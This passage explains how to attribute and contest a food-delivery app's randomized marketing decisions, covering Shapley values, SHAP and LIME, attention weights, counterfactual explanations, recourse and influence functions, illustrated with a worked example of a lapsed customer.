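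To compare attribution with the marked records, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small model to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked departures from the user's intent as most influential, followed by losing track and errors in using tools. This ranking shows which faults matter most to the prediction across all runs, but the researchers could not use it to find what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. They could identify a specific fault for each run from the marked records.

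The experiment is weaker evidence than this contrast suggests. SHAP had only six yes-or-no marks as input, so it could not have identified a step in a run. The LIME results cover only the job adverts. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's marks are partly subjective and that the method depends on complete logs. Their percentages for the airline tasks are consistent with 19 failures and 31 successes, but elsewhere they report 22 and 28.

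The conclusion still holds for the marketing case, but for a simpler reason. Feature attribution works from a model's inputs and output, so it cannot reveal what happened outside the model. For the lapsed customer's propensity, it would show two traits that favoured the discount, but not an expired offer, a gap in the catalogue or the draw that decided her message.

### When several companies hold the records

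The customer will complain to the food-delivery app, but the app may not have the log. One supplier may run the policy and store its random draws, another may apply the caps and send the message, and Apple or Google delivers it to her phone. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, argues that EU law is getting better at settling which organization must answer for a decision, but that this organization often lacks the evidence to explain it. Companies that connect to an outside AI service tend to log its inputs and outputs but often leave out the model version, configuration and thresholds that shaped the result.

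Suppliers' records can differ considerably in what they contain. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) checked sample records in six vendors' formats for AI agents against a list of seven properties, such as the policy that applied and the reasoning behind the action. Between 43% and 86% of the properties were fully recoverable, depending on the format. In this small pilot, one person assessed a single demonstration example per format, so the results show that formats differ but not how real deployments compare.

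One remedy is to collect evidence from every stage when a dispute arises. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) instead proposes making a single record at the time of the decision that someone can understand on its own. Its examples are objects such as images and registry entries, but the idea suits a chain of suppliers because the app would not depend on each supplier having kept its logs. However, the app would have to store another copy of the customer's data. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds a test for such a record, which is whether someone can use it to reconstruct both the decision and the context in which the system made it.

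An auditor can apply this test by replaying decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, recommends sampling past decisions, rerunning them from the records, and reporting how often the results match and why any differ. The auditor should not need the agent's own account of its reasons, which can be false. For the lapsed customer, a replay would feed the stored features and seed into the stored policy. If it returned 5.4 and 6.0, the auditor would not have to rely on the app's claim that the discount lost a random draw.

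## Measure how much each customer feature counted

The app chose the lapsed customer's message at random, with odds that depended on her features. She had a 31% chance of getting the new-restaurant message, compared with 56% for the average customer. Feature attribution divides that gap among the pieces of data the app had about her.

The most common way to divide credit among a customer's features comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing the result of a joint effort among people who contributed unequally. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two do together. Under Shapley's rule, the parties join one at a time, in every possible order, and each party's share is the fraction of orders in which it turns a minority into a majority.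 That fraction is a third for every party, so the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as each of the others.

For a customer decision, features replace the parties and the chance of a message replaces the vote. Let v(S) be the chance that the policy sends a discount when it has only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

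where n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change when the policy also gets feature i. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.
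- *Symmetry*: two features get equal values if adding either one always changes the output by the same amount.
- *Nullity*: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if a company uses one policy for 90% of decisions and another for 10%, a feature's value is the same 90–10 average of its values under the two policies.

### The lapsed customer's two traits

For the lapsed customer, the calculation needs four numbers:

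| What the policy has | Chance of a discount |
|---|---|
| Neither trait | 44.26% |
| Only that she has lapsed | 55.74% |
| Only that she uses coupons | 57.66% |
| Both traits | 69.15% |

The top row is the average chance over all customers. The second is the average over lapsed customers. Of these, the 30% who use coupons have a 69% chance, and the rest have a 50% chance. The third is the average over coupon users, calculated the same way.

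Adding the lapse raises the chance by 11.5 points whether it comes first (from 44.26% to 55.74%) or second (from 57.66% to 69.15%), so its Shapley value is 11.5 points. Coupon use adds 13.4 points in either order. Together they account for the 24.9-point gap between her and the average customer.

Coupon use counts for more than lapsing, even though the policy's formula adds one point of lift for each trait. Either trait raises a customer's chance by about 19.1 points, from 31% to 50% or from 50% to 69%. But 40% of customers have lapsed and only 30% use coupons, so the average already includes more of the effect of lapsing. Learning that she uses coupons therefore raises the estimate more than learning that she has lapsed.

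The signs reverse for the message she actually got, because the chances of the two messages add up to 100%. Her lapse contributes −11.5 points and her coupon use −13.4, which lowers the chance of the new restaurant message from 55.7% to 30.9%. A report that ranked features by absolute size and printed them as "top reasons" would list coupon use first and the lapse second. She would wrongly conclude that these traits led to the message, although both made it less likely. The report has to keep the minus signs, and when every large value is negative, the analyst has to look for the reason outside the features.

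The analyst can also include the random draws by adding a third input, the distance of each draw from its mean, and explaining whether the app sent a discount. It sent this customer none, so her value is 0%, against an average of 44.3%. The draws then get −56.7 points, the lapse +5.7 and coupon use +6.7. Her traits get half their earlier credit because these draws would have made the discount lose for any customer.

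### Which output to explain

A Shapley value explains whichever number the analyst feeds into the formula. For this customer, the analyst could choose at least five:

| Output | Has lapsed | Uses coupons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the discount | +11.5 points | +13.4 points |
| Chance of the new restaurant | −11.5 points | −13.4 points |
| Estimated lift of the discount | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Estimated lift of the new restaurant | 0 | 0 |
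| Expected lift from whichever message she gets | +0.11 | +0.13 |

The fourth row is the most dangerous. The customer got the new restaurant message, which has an estimated lift of 5 for everyone, so an analyst who explained its score would find that her traits had no effect. In fact, they cut her chance of getting it from 56% to 31%.

The last row measures how much the app gains by using her traits to choose her message. If the app gave her discounts only as often as it gives them to the average customer, her expected lift would be 5.44 points instead of 5.69.

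Explaining a score can also give credit to a feature that doesn't affect the choice, as with payday. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of a program that crosses a small grid to a goal by always walking north. In the squares farther from the goal, the row number gets a Shapley value of −0.5 because it lowers the expected score, although the program would still walk north without it.

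To explain why the policy favoured one message, an analyst should therefore use the propensity. Beechey and colleagues keep these calculations separate in a framework called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL).

### Compared with whom

The values also depend on the baseline, which so far has been the average customer. If the analyst compares her with customers who have neither trait, the lapse and the coupon use contribute 19.1 points each. If the analyst compares her only with lapsed customers, as in a campaign that might try to win them back, the lapse contributes nothing and coupon use still contributes 13.4 points. All of these are correct Shapley values for the same customer under the same policy, so a report that gives them without the baseline is incomplete.

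*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, makes the same point about most of them. It also warns that the values describe associations relative to a chosen reference group, and that they show what would happen if someone changed a feature only under certain assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often.

When the average customer is the baseline, a feature's values average to zero across all customers, so that average can't show how much the feature influences the policy as a whole. The lapse, for example, is worth +11.5 points for the 40% of customers who have lapsed and −7.7 for the 60% who haven't. Beechey and colleagues prove that this happens for every feature and every policy when the output is an action's probability. Analysts can rank features overall by averaging the sizes of the values without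 their signs, but the ranking doesn't show which message a feature favours.

### What to assume about missing features

Calculating v(S) requires an assumption about what the policy would do without some of its inputs. The *marginal* approach replaces the missing inputs with values from randomly chosen customers, while the *conditional* approach uses only customers who match the customer being explained on the features in S. In the food-delivery example, both approaches give the same result because lapsing and coupon use are unrelated.

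The marginal and conditional approaches give different results when features overlap. Suppose the app also stored a flag for "no order in 30 days" that always matched the lapsed label, and the policy did not use it. Under the marginal approach, the flag would get zero and the lapsed label would keep its 11.5 points. Under the conditional approach, each would get 5.7, because both give the same information about her.

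The marginal approach is suited to checking whether the policy used a feature, but it runs the policy on impossible customers, such as a lapsed customer whose flag shows a recent order. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach because they think a policy's response to an impossible case can't be interpreted.

The self-driving car's right turn at the first junction shows how much can depend on this assumption. If the car follows only the arrow and would choose at random without it, the arrow gets all the credit for the turn. If the car could also work out the turn from the distance, the arrow and the distance get equal credit. In either case the car turns right when it can see the whole sign, so watching it at that junction would not show which account was correct.

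### SHAP, LIME and policies with many features

The formula needs four values of v for two features, 65,536 for 16, and about 10³⁴ for the 113 features in the email campaign that Li and colleagues studied. Software therefore has to estimate Shapley values.

SHAP, a popular Python package, includes several ways to measure how much a feature counted. One of them puts the features in a random order and picks another customer at random. It combines the original customer's values for the features that come before the one being measured with the other customer's values for the rest. It then switches the measured feature to the original customer's value and records how much the output changes. The average change over many repetitions approaches the feature's marginal Shapley value.

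LIME makes many slightly altered versions of the customer's data, gets the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the features.

In the food-delivery example, LIME would credit each trait with 19.1 points, while SHAP would give 11.5 and 13.4. The results differ because LIME estimates how much the chance changes when a customer gains or loses a trait, and SHAP measures how far the trait moves her chance from the average. A marketer could check this by hand because the example has only four types of customer, but with a large neural network it is much harder to tell whether two tools disagree because they measure different things or because one is inaccurate.

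Sampling also has to start again for each new customer and each new version of the policy. To avoid this, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two extra models. The first takes records with some features blanked out and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Customers who differ only in the blanked-out features give it identical inputs, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is v(S). The second model learns to produce the Shapley values directly for any customer and action. A company can then explain many decisions with little extra computation and keep training the models as the policy changes. The method can also use data collected under a different policy, which matters to a company that cannot run new experiments just to explain decisions.

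Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method would give exact values if both models were flexible enough and perfectly trained. In practice, each model adds some error. A final step makes the values add up to the right total by spreading any discrepancy equally over the features, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are right.

### Attention weights

Engineers can also build a model that puts visible weights on its inputs. *Customer Acquisition via Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Song, Wang and Yao, describes such a model, built with data from a digital bank in China that lends to small businesses. The bank advertises in 96 outside apps. Whenever a potential customer opens one, the bank's system shows one of 195 ads or none. The data covered 50,000 people from June to December 2019 and included about 1.7 million ads shown, 77,210 clicks and 81 applications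 for credit. The researchers valued a click at 2.60 yuan and an application at 260 yuan, and set the cost of showing each ad at 0.075 yuan.

Their model condenses a person's history and fixed characteristics, such as age, city and industry, into a list of numbers called a *query*. It compares the query with each feature of the current opportunity, such as the app, the weekday and the type of location, and gives each feature an *attention weight*. The weights add up to 1. The model multiplies the features by their weights, then uses the result and the query to estimate the long-run revenue from each possible ad.

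Song and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the people and tested it on recorded sequences from the rest. Over six interactions it earned an estimated 0.400 yuan per person, compared with 0.341 for the type of bandit system the bank was using. Over a single interaction it did worse, at 0.041 against 0.057. A similar network without attention earned 0.399 over six interactions, so adding attention weights did not reduce revenue. These are estimates from old records, not results from a live test. Clicks made up about 90% of the revenue in the data, so the results are weak evidence of whether the model would bring in more borrowers.

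Many of the weights made sense. For an ad that stressed the bank's backing by a large technology company, the ten highest-weighted features included two of that company's own apps. Restaurants and shops carried weight for an ad for "micro-enterprises", while companies and factories carried weight for a similar ad for "enterprises". But the time since the person's last interaction ranked first in every list that Song and colleagues published. To find what distinguished one group, they had to exclude 26 features that ranked highly almost everywhere.

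A common objection is that a feature can have a large weight without influencing the decision. Song and colleagues tested this by removing the weights, highest first, until the decision changed, as Serrano and Smith had done with language models in 2019. Song and colleagues report that Serrano and Smith had to remove about 90% of the weights on average. In the bank's case, removing 7.1% was enough. They think the results differ because words in a text overlap in meaning, so the rest of a sentence can make up for a missing word, whereas the app and the weekday are largely independent. The test is good evidence that the highest weights influence this model's decisions.

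The attention weights are still a poor measure of how much each customer feature counted. They cover only the advertising opportunity. The person's age, industry and past clicks enter through the query, which also goes directly into the revenue estimate without any visible weight. Attention weights also cannot be negative, so they don't show whether a feature counted for or against showing an ad. If the food-delivery app put such weights on customer traits, the lapse and the coupon use could both rank highly even if they had made the message less likely.

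Song and colleagues also found that opportunities with at least five of their ten highest-weighted features earned 0.48 yuan over six interactions, compared with 0.17 for those with two or fewer. They take this as a sign that the weights identify features that raise revenue. But nobody assigned people to apps or locations at random, and people in the higher-earning group might have clicked more whichever ads they saw.

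For comparison, they applied TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences of events, to the network without attention. In one case, the model decided not to show an ad, mainly because of the person's reactions in the two previous interactions and the time of the current one. In another, it chose a particular ad mainly because of the current app, location, weekday and hour. Two cases prove little about the model as a whole, but they show that attribution can measure the influence of a customer's history, which the attention weights leave out.

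### Where attributions mislead

People can easily make up a convincing story about a set of Shapley values, even when the values are wrong. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the values for two coordinates in a simulated taxi game and wrote an interpretation of the result. When they corrected the mistake in 2025, they judged the interpretation incomplete rather than entirely wrong, because it had considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over. They recommend treating such interpretations as hypotheses to test.

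Correlated features cause a more basic problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio. Because the two are closely related, a model can rely mostly on either one and predict about equally well. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed can therefore change which one SHAP ranks first, and so change the reason a lender gives for refusing a loan.

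Caraker and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. If two equally good models rely on two features in opposite ways, a method has to change its ranking between the models, give a ranking that is wrong for one of them, or leave the two features unranked. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%.

The rankings flip about half the time when the two features matter equally, and less often when one matters more. It is unclear how large the difference has to be to prevent flips, because for features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the ranking flips in 48% of comparisons in one of their simulations and never in another. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and, if features are still tied, reporting them as a group, such as "income and debt ratio together". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also favours attributing to groups,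 after showing that the usual methods can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features.

These rankings describe a model's behaviour across many cases. To explain a single decision, the analyst can compute Shapley values from the stored version of the policy that made it. Those values don't change once the analyst has chosen an output, a baseline and a way to treat missing features. But if the app retrained its policy overnight, an identical customer could get a different explanation the next day, even if her chance of a discount had hardly changed.

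*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting whether more of a feature would raise the output, even for a single fixed model. This matters because people often read a positive value as a sign that it would. A Shapley value compares the customer with a baseline that may be far from her, so it need not reflect how the model behaves close to her.

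Suppose the chance of a discount depended only on the days since a customer's last order, rising to 80% at day 60 and then falling by one percentage point a day. A customer at day 70 would have a 70% chance. If the average were 44%, her 70 days would get a value of +26 points. Each further day would lower her chance, even though this value is positive.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on neural networks trained on standard datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the direction in which the model's output changed. SHAP performed close to random guessing. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

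The theorem does not cover linear models or features with only a few possible values, so it does not apply to the lapsed customer's two yes-or-no traits. *Sum-of-Parts* calls it unsurprising that a simple sum fails to describe a very complex model, but people who use Shapley values may not expect this. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results.

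To find out what would happen if a feature changed, they recommend changing it and running the model again. If the analyst changes the customer's record from "lapsed" to "not lapsed" and reruns the stored policy, the customer's chance of a discount falls from 69% to 50%. The analyst doesn't have to choose a baseline or decide how to fill in missing features.

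## Find what would have changed the decision

Rerunning the stored policy with one feature changed only tests a change the analyst has already thought of. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change in the customer's features that would have produced the decision she preferred. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this for automated decisions. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because his income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. He can use that explanation without knowing how the model works.

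A program finds the change by making this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real features, x′ the altered ones, f(x′) the model's output for x′, y′ the output she wanted, and d the distance between x and x′. The first term penalizes outputs far from y′, and the second penalizes large changes to her features. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. It also runs the search from several random starting points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor answer.

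### What counts as the smallest change

The analyst has to put changes in income and years of employment on one scale to compare them. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, then add up the results. Looking for the smallest total tends to leave most features unchanged.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their college grades, entrance exam score and race. One student had a college average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With raw squared distances, she would have needed a college average of 8.4 to get an average prediction, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the recommended distance, she would have needed an exam score of 34.9 and the same college grades.

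The search also returned impossible values for race, such as −0.3, until Wachter and colleagues restricted it to the two codes in the data. For both black students in their sample, it then changed race to white as well as raising the exam score. Nobody can follow advice to change race, but the result is valuable evidence of discrimination. The features the search is allowed to change should therefore depend on the purpose of the explanation.

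When a customer changes one feature, others may change too. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a borrower who needs either $5,000 more income or six more months in his job to get a loan. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment goes back to zero and the lender may still refuse. If he waits for a raise, both features improve, so he may need less than $5,000 in extra income.

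Feasible advice can also depend on an uncertain prediction. In *From Explaining to Enabling*, Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) describe a flood-insurance customer who could move the insured contents upstairs. This would lower the model's predicted loss ratio from 0.46 to 0.31, but the model's upper estimate after the move was 0.56, above the original prediction. They therefore also require that the actual outcome is likely to meet the target. In synthetic data on drivers, only 0.2% to 3.8% of recommendations passed this test at 80% confidence, depending on the search method.

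All these choices let a company pick the explanation it prefers. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job who is refused a loan. She would have got the loan if she were a man earning €28,000, which changes two features. She would also have got it if she were a year older, earned €26,000 and had a permanent job, which changes three features but is closer to her actual application on a normalized scale. A lender that wants to hide its reliance on gender can look at both explanations, then give the second and say it chose by distance. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect such selection, even with full access to the procedure. It is safer to fix the distance measure and the permitted features before anyone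 sees the results.

### Checking every nearby case

When features take only a limited number of values, a program can check the possibilities one by one. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for policies learned by reinforcement learning. It measures the distance between two cases by adding up the steps moved on each numerical feature and counting one for each categorical feature that changes. The program starts from the real case and checks the policy's action in every case one step away. If the action is the same, it goes on to that case's neighbours, and if the action differs, it records the case as a counterfactual and stops there. It can't miss the nearest counterfactual, because every closer case has the same action as the real one, so the search continues through it.

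The program reports these nearest counterfactuals together with the *robustness region*, the connected set of cases in which the action stays the same. Elashkin and Grumberg tried it on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. When the trained taxi was driving south towards a passenger, the region held 125 cases. When it picked up the passenger, the region held three cases, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should. A small region can therefore be a sign of precision or of fragility, depending on the action. In a different grid game, the region around one forward move held only two cases, which they took as a sign that the policy was brittle there.

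The search is exact, but it gets slow when the region is large, and its answers depend on how the user divides a situation into features. It also assumes a deterministic policy. Under Thompson sampling, the food-delivery app could send different messages for the same customer, and the program might report that a feature changed the message when the difference came from random sampling.

### New draw or same draw

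When a policy is random, "would this customer have got the discount if her features had been different?" can mean two things. The analyst can change her features and let the system draw again, which gives a probability, or change them and keep the random numbers used in the original decision, which gives a yes or a no. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) calls the first version *interventional* and reserves *counterfactual* for the second, which looks back at one particular case.

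The same-draw calculation follows the three steps that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses to define a counterfactual. The analyst first works out the noise from what happened. The lapsed customer's log shows 5.4 for the discount, 0.6 below its estimate, and 6.0 for the new restaurant, 1.0 above its estimate. The analyst then changes the customer's features, and finally adds the same noise to the new estimates.

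| Her features | Chance of a discount, new draw | Discount, same noise | New restaurant, same noise | Message, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 69% | 5.4 | 6.0 | New restaurant |
| One trait | 50% | 4.4 | 6.0 | New restaurant |
| Neither trait | 31% | 3.4 | 6.0 | New restaurant |

Chance had shifted the comparison by 1.6 points against the discount, so the system would have chosen the discount only if its estimate had been more than 1.6 points above the new restaurant's. No combination of these two features gives the discount a lead of more than 1 point, so changing them would not have got her the discount that day.

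With the noise fixed, the policy is deterministic, so STACHE could handle it. It would visit all four types of customer, find the new restaurant each time and finish without a counterfactual. A search can work correctly and still find nothing, because *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some types of counterfactual do not exist for every case. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) gives a scoring rule that has no randomness but still leaves some people with no way to succeed. Applicants need a point from every feature they can change, and one feature they can't change takes away more than a point.

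The message could still have changed without any change to her features. The system would have chosen the discount if the discount's estimate had been a little over 0.6 points higher, and a marketer could have raised it that much by increasing the discount's weight.

The log matters more for other customers, such as someone with neither trait who also got the new restaurant. Having both traits would have added 2 points to the discount's score, enough to change the decision if the discount had lost by less than 2, as it did for about 55% of such customers. If the draws were recorded, the app can tell each customer whether having both traits would have changed the decision. Otherwise, it can give only the 55% estimate or the new-draw answer, which is 69%.

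The same-draw answer also depends on how the program turns random numbers into messages. Suppose the app drew one number between 0 and 1 and assigned the first part of that range to the more likely message and the rest to the other. For a customer with both traits, a number below 0.69 would mean the discount, so this customer must have drawn a number above 0.69. For a customer with neither trait, a number below 0.69 would mean the new restaurant, and a higher one would mean the discount. The propensities are the same as before, but under this scheme she would have got the discount if she had neither trait.

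Oberst and Sontag use a similar example to show that data on outcomes isn't enough to identify the mechanism that produced them. They were writing about patients, and researchers have to assume a mechanism there because nobody can inspect it. But a company can read its own code, if it kept the version that ran.

Some systems deliberately reuse a random draw. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a program that builds its random seed from the user's ID and the query, so that people who repeat a question see the same suggestions. In such a system, the answer you get by holding the draw fixed also predicts what happens if the user asks again.

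### Changing the decision or challenging it

*Recourse* is what a customer can change about her situation to get a different decision next time, and *contestability* is her ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that researchers have worked mostly on recourse, and that the usual explanations give people little they can use to contest a decision.

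They begin by defining a wrong decision. For a loan:

- The *normatively correct* decision is to approve the applicant if she will in fact repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve her if the true probability of repayment, given her features, is above a threshold the lender has chosen.
- The *actual* decision compares the model's estimate with that threshold, using the features on record. Both the estimate and the record may be wrong.

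A decision is normatively or epistemically *contestable* if it differs from the normatively or epistemically correct one. Both standards are based on the lender's own aims, so an applicant who can prove her case should win without disputing those aims. A decision is *somewhere contestable* if the model makes an epistemically wrong decision about some case close to hers, which is a much weaker finding.

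Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and looked for the closest counterfactual to any refusal. They found an applicant whom the model would have approved if the requested amount had been 1,382 instead of 1,344. It seems absurd that asking for more should help, and that two such similar requests should get different answers. But the mistake could be the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382, and the counterfactual doesn't show which. (The tree was deliberately overfitted. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.)

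Suppose each applicant's score equals her true probability of repayment and loans should go only to those scoring above 0.5, but a faulty model approves scores between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant who scores 0.2 and approves another who scores just above 0.25. The first applicant can fairly complain of inconsistency, but the model was right to refuse her and should have refused the other applicant too.

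LIME gives even weaker grounds. If it shows that a larger loan request raises the chance of approval, and common sense is right that it shouldn't, some probability estimate near the applicant is wrong, but all the decisions near her may still be correct. A third method, Anchors, finds conditions that keep the decision the same for almost everyone nearby who meets them, such as a long loan combined with a poor current-account record. If an applicant rightly believes that her savings should outweigh those conditions, the conflict again proves only that there is an error somewhere near her.

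Three other kinds of evidence bear on the applicant's own case.

*Wrong feature values* give a loan applicant the clearest grounds for contesting a refusal. If she proves that her record is wrong and the model approves the corrected one, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To find such errors, she needs to see her data and try other values in the model.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally good models disagree about the customer. Suppose a lender trains 100 models in equally defensible ways, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues count this disagreement as one ground for reversing the decision, but it seems a better reason for reviewing it. The minimum chance of error can never exceed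 50%, so disagreement alone can't show that a refusal was probably wrong. Models that all agree may also share the same mistake.

*Neglected evidence* is relevant information that the model never had. For example, if software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student might produce dated drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more errors on average when it has more information. In practice, a lender has no model that can use whatever an applicant might bring, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

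### A loan refusal and a marketing message

These routes are workable for the credit applicant. She could show that a court judgment on her file belongs to someone with the same name, ask how other equally good models would have judged her, or produce a new employment contract. She and the bank also agree that she should get the loan only if she will repay it. Neither will find out whether the refusal was wrong, because without the loan they can't see whether she would have repaid it.

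A wrong decision is harder to define for the food-delivery message, because the app wants extra orders and the customer may just want a cheaper dinner. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the two sides' goals are aligned, but acknowledge that in many real settings they are not. Their definitions also rely on a yes-or-no fact about the person, such as whether she will repay a loan. For the food-delivery app, that fact would be which of two messages would have brought more orders from the customer, and the app can send only one at a time.

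If the right message is the one with the higher estimate, then the app deliberately sends the wrong message about 17% of the time to learn, and the lapsed customer received one of those. If a message is instead right when the app chooses it by a fair draw at the correct odds, hers was right. She could contest it only by showing that the odds were wrong or that the app did not follow the draw.

Wrong records still matter under that standard. Suppose the app had failed to record that another lapsed customer uses coupons, and the new restaurant had won her draw. With the correct record, her chance of a discount would have been 69% instead of 50%. Correcting the record adds a point to the discount's draw, which would have reversed the result in about 38% of such cases. The log shows whether hers is one of them.

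The lapsed customer in the example gains no new argument from disagreement between models, because Thompson sampling already acts on that disagreement. Each draw is like consulting one plausible model, and the new restaurant comes out ahead in 31% of them. Evidence the app neglected could help her more. For example, if she has moved out of the restaurant's delivery area, the message was pointless regardless of the draw, and the app should correct its data before sending another.

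### When the advice expires

Customers need time to act on recourse, and the company may retrain its model in the meantime. The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to retraining because it lies just past the decision boundary. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) points out that retraining on the same data with new random choices may be enough to invalidate it.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often advice still works after a model changes. They generated advice for neural networks on four datasets, then tested it on models altered in eight ways, including new training data, a new random start and a different architecture. Advice from the method of Wachter and colleagues still worked in 52% of cases on home-equity credit data and in 59% to 68% on the other datasets. Yet even the most disruptive kind of change, retraining on a resampled dataset,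 altered only 4.9% of the models' predictions. Nearly all the advice from RobX, a method that looks for stable cases farther from the decision boundary, remained valid, but on the credit data it required changes to people's features that were more than twice as large.

Outside events can have the same effect. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that population trends can invalidate even advice designed to be robust. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) adds that when places are limited, an applicant may do everything asked of her and still lose to others who followed the same advice. It proposes advice that stays valid for a stated period.

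The advice can also stop working when many people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) imagine an employer whose model favours applicants with a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earning the degree makes people better engineers. GitHub activity is normally a sign of skill, but anyone can fake it with a tool that posts daily updates. If many applicants do so, the next model learns to ignore it. In a simulation based on college admissions data, acceptance among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after the model was retrained, but it did not fall among those whose advice targeted causes of good performance. König and colleagues had made the superficial changes easier to make, so the standard methods always recommended them.

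The food-delivery app would run into this if it told customers that lapsing and using coupons raise the chance of a discount from 31% to 69%. Even if the policy didn't change, about three in ten customers who followed the advice would get the new restaurant. Some regular customers would stop ordering for a month to count as lapsed. Many of them would have come back without a discount, so the discount's measured effect on lapsed customers would shrink. If the retrained formula then dropped the extra point for lapsing, customers who had stopped ordering for the month and used coupons would have a 50% chance of a discount instead of the promised 69%.

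## Trace the decision back to the data it was learned from

The estimates used to choose the lapsed customer's message were learned from earlier customers' behavior, so she could also ask which of those customers influenced them. Suppose the app got its 5-point estimate for the new restaurant by comparing two groups. Of 700 customers who received the message, 91 ordered (13%), and of 700 who received nothing, 56 ordered (8%). With groups of this size, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, the same as the spread in the example.

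The most direct form of data attribution is *leave-one-out*, which compares the model's results before and after deleting one observation and retraining. If the app deletes the record of one of the 91 customers who ordered, the order rate falls from 91/700 to 90/699 and the estimated lift falls from 5 to 4.88 percentage points. The lapsed customer's chance of getting the new restaurant message then drops from 30.9% to 28.7%. Deleting the record of someone who got the message and did not order would instead raise her chance by 0.3 percentage points.

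The statisticians Cook and Weisberg described the method in 1982, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). Measuring all n observations this way requires training n + 1 models. The email campaign that Li and colleagues studied had some 200,000 decisions, so it would require about that many models.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

*Influence functions* approximate leave-one-out from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into machine learning from statistics. The method uses *gradients*, which give the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as its parameters change:

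change in error on the case ≈ (1/n) × g(case)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(observation)

The analyst starts with g(observation), the gradient of the error on the past observation, which shows how that error changes with the parameters. H is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the error on the whole dataset rises as the parameters move in each direction from their fitted values. Multiplying g(observation) by the inverse of H estimates how the parameters would shift if the observation were removed. Multiplying that shift by g(case), the gradient for the case to be explained, estimates the change in the error on that case. For the app's 13% order rate, the same approach predicts that deleting one order lowers the rate by 0.1243 percentage points, compared with an actual fall of 0.1245.

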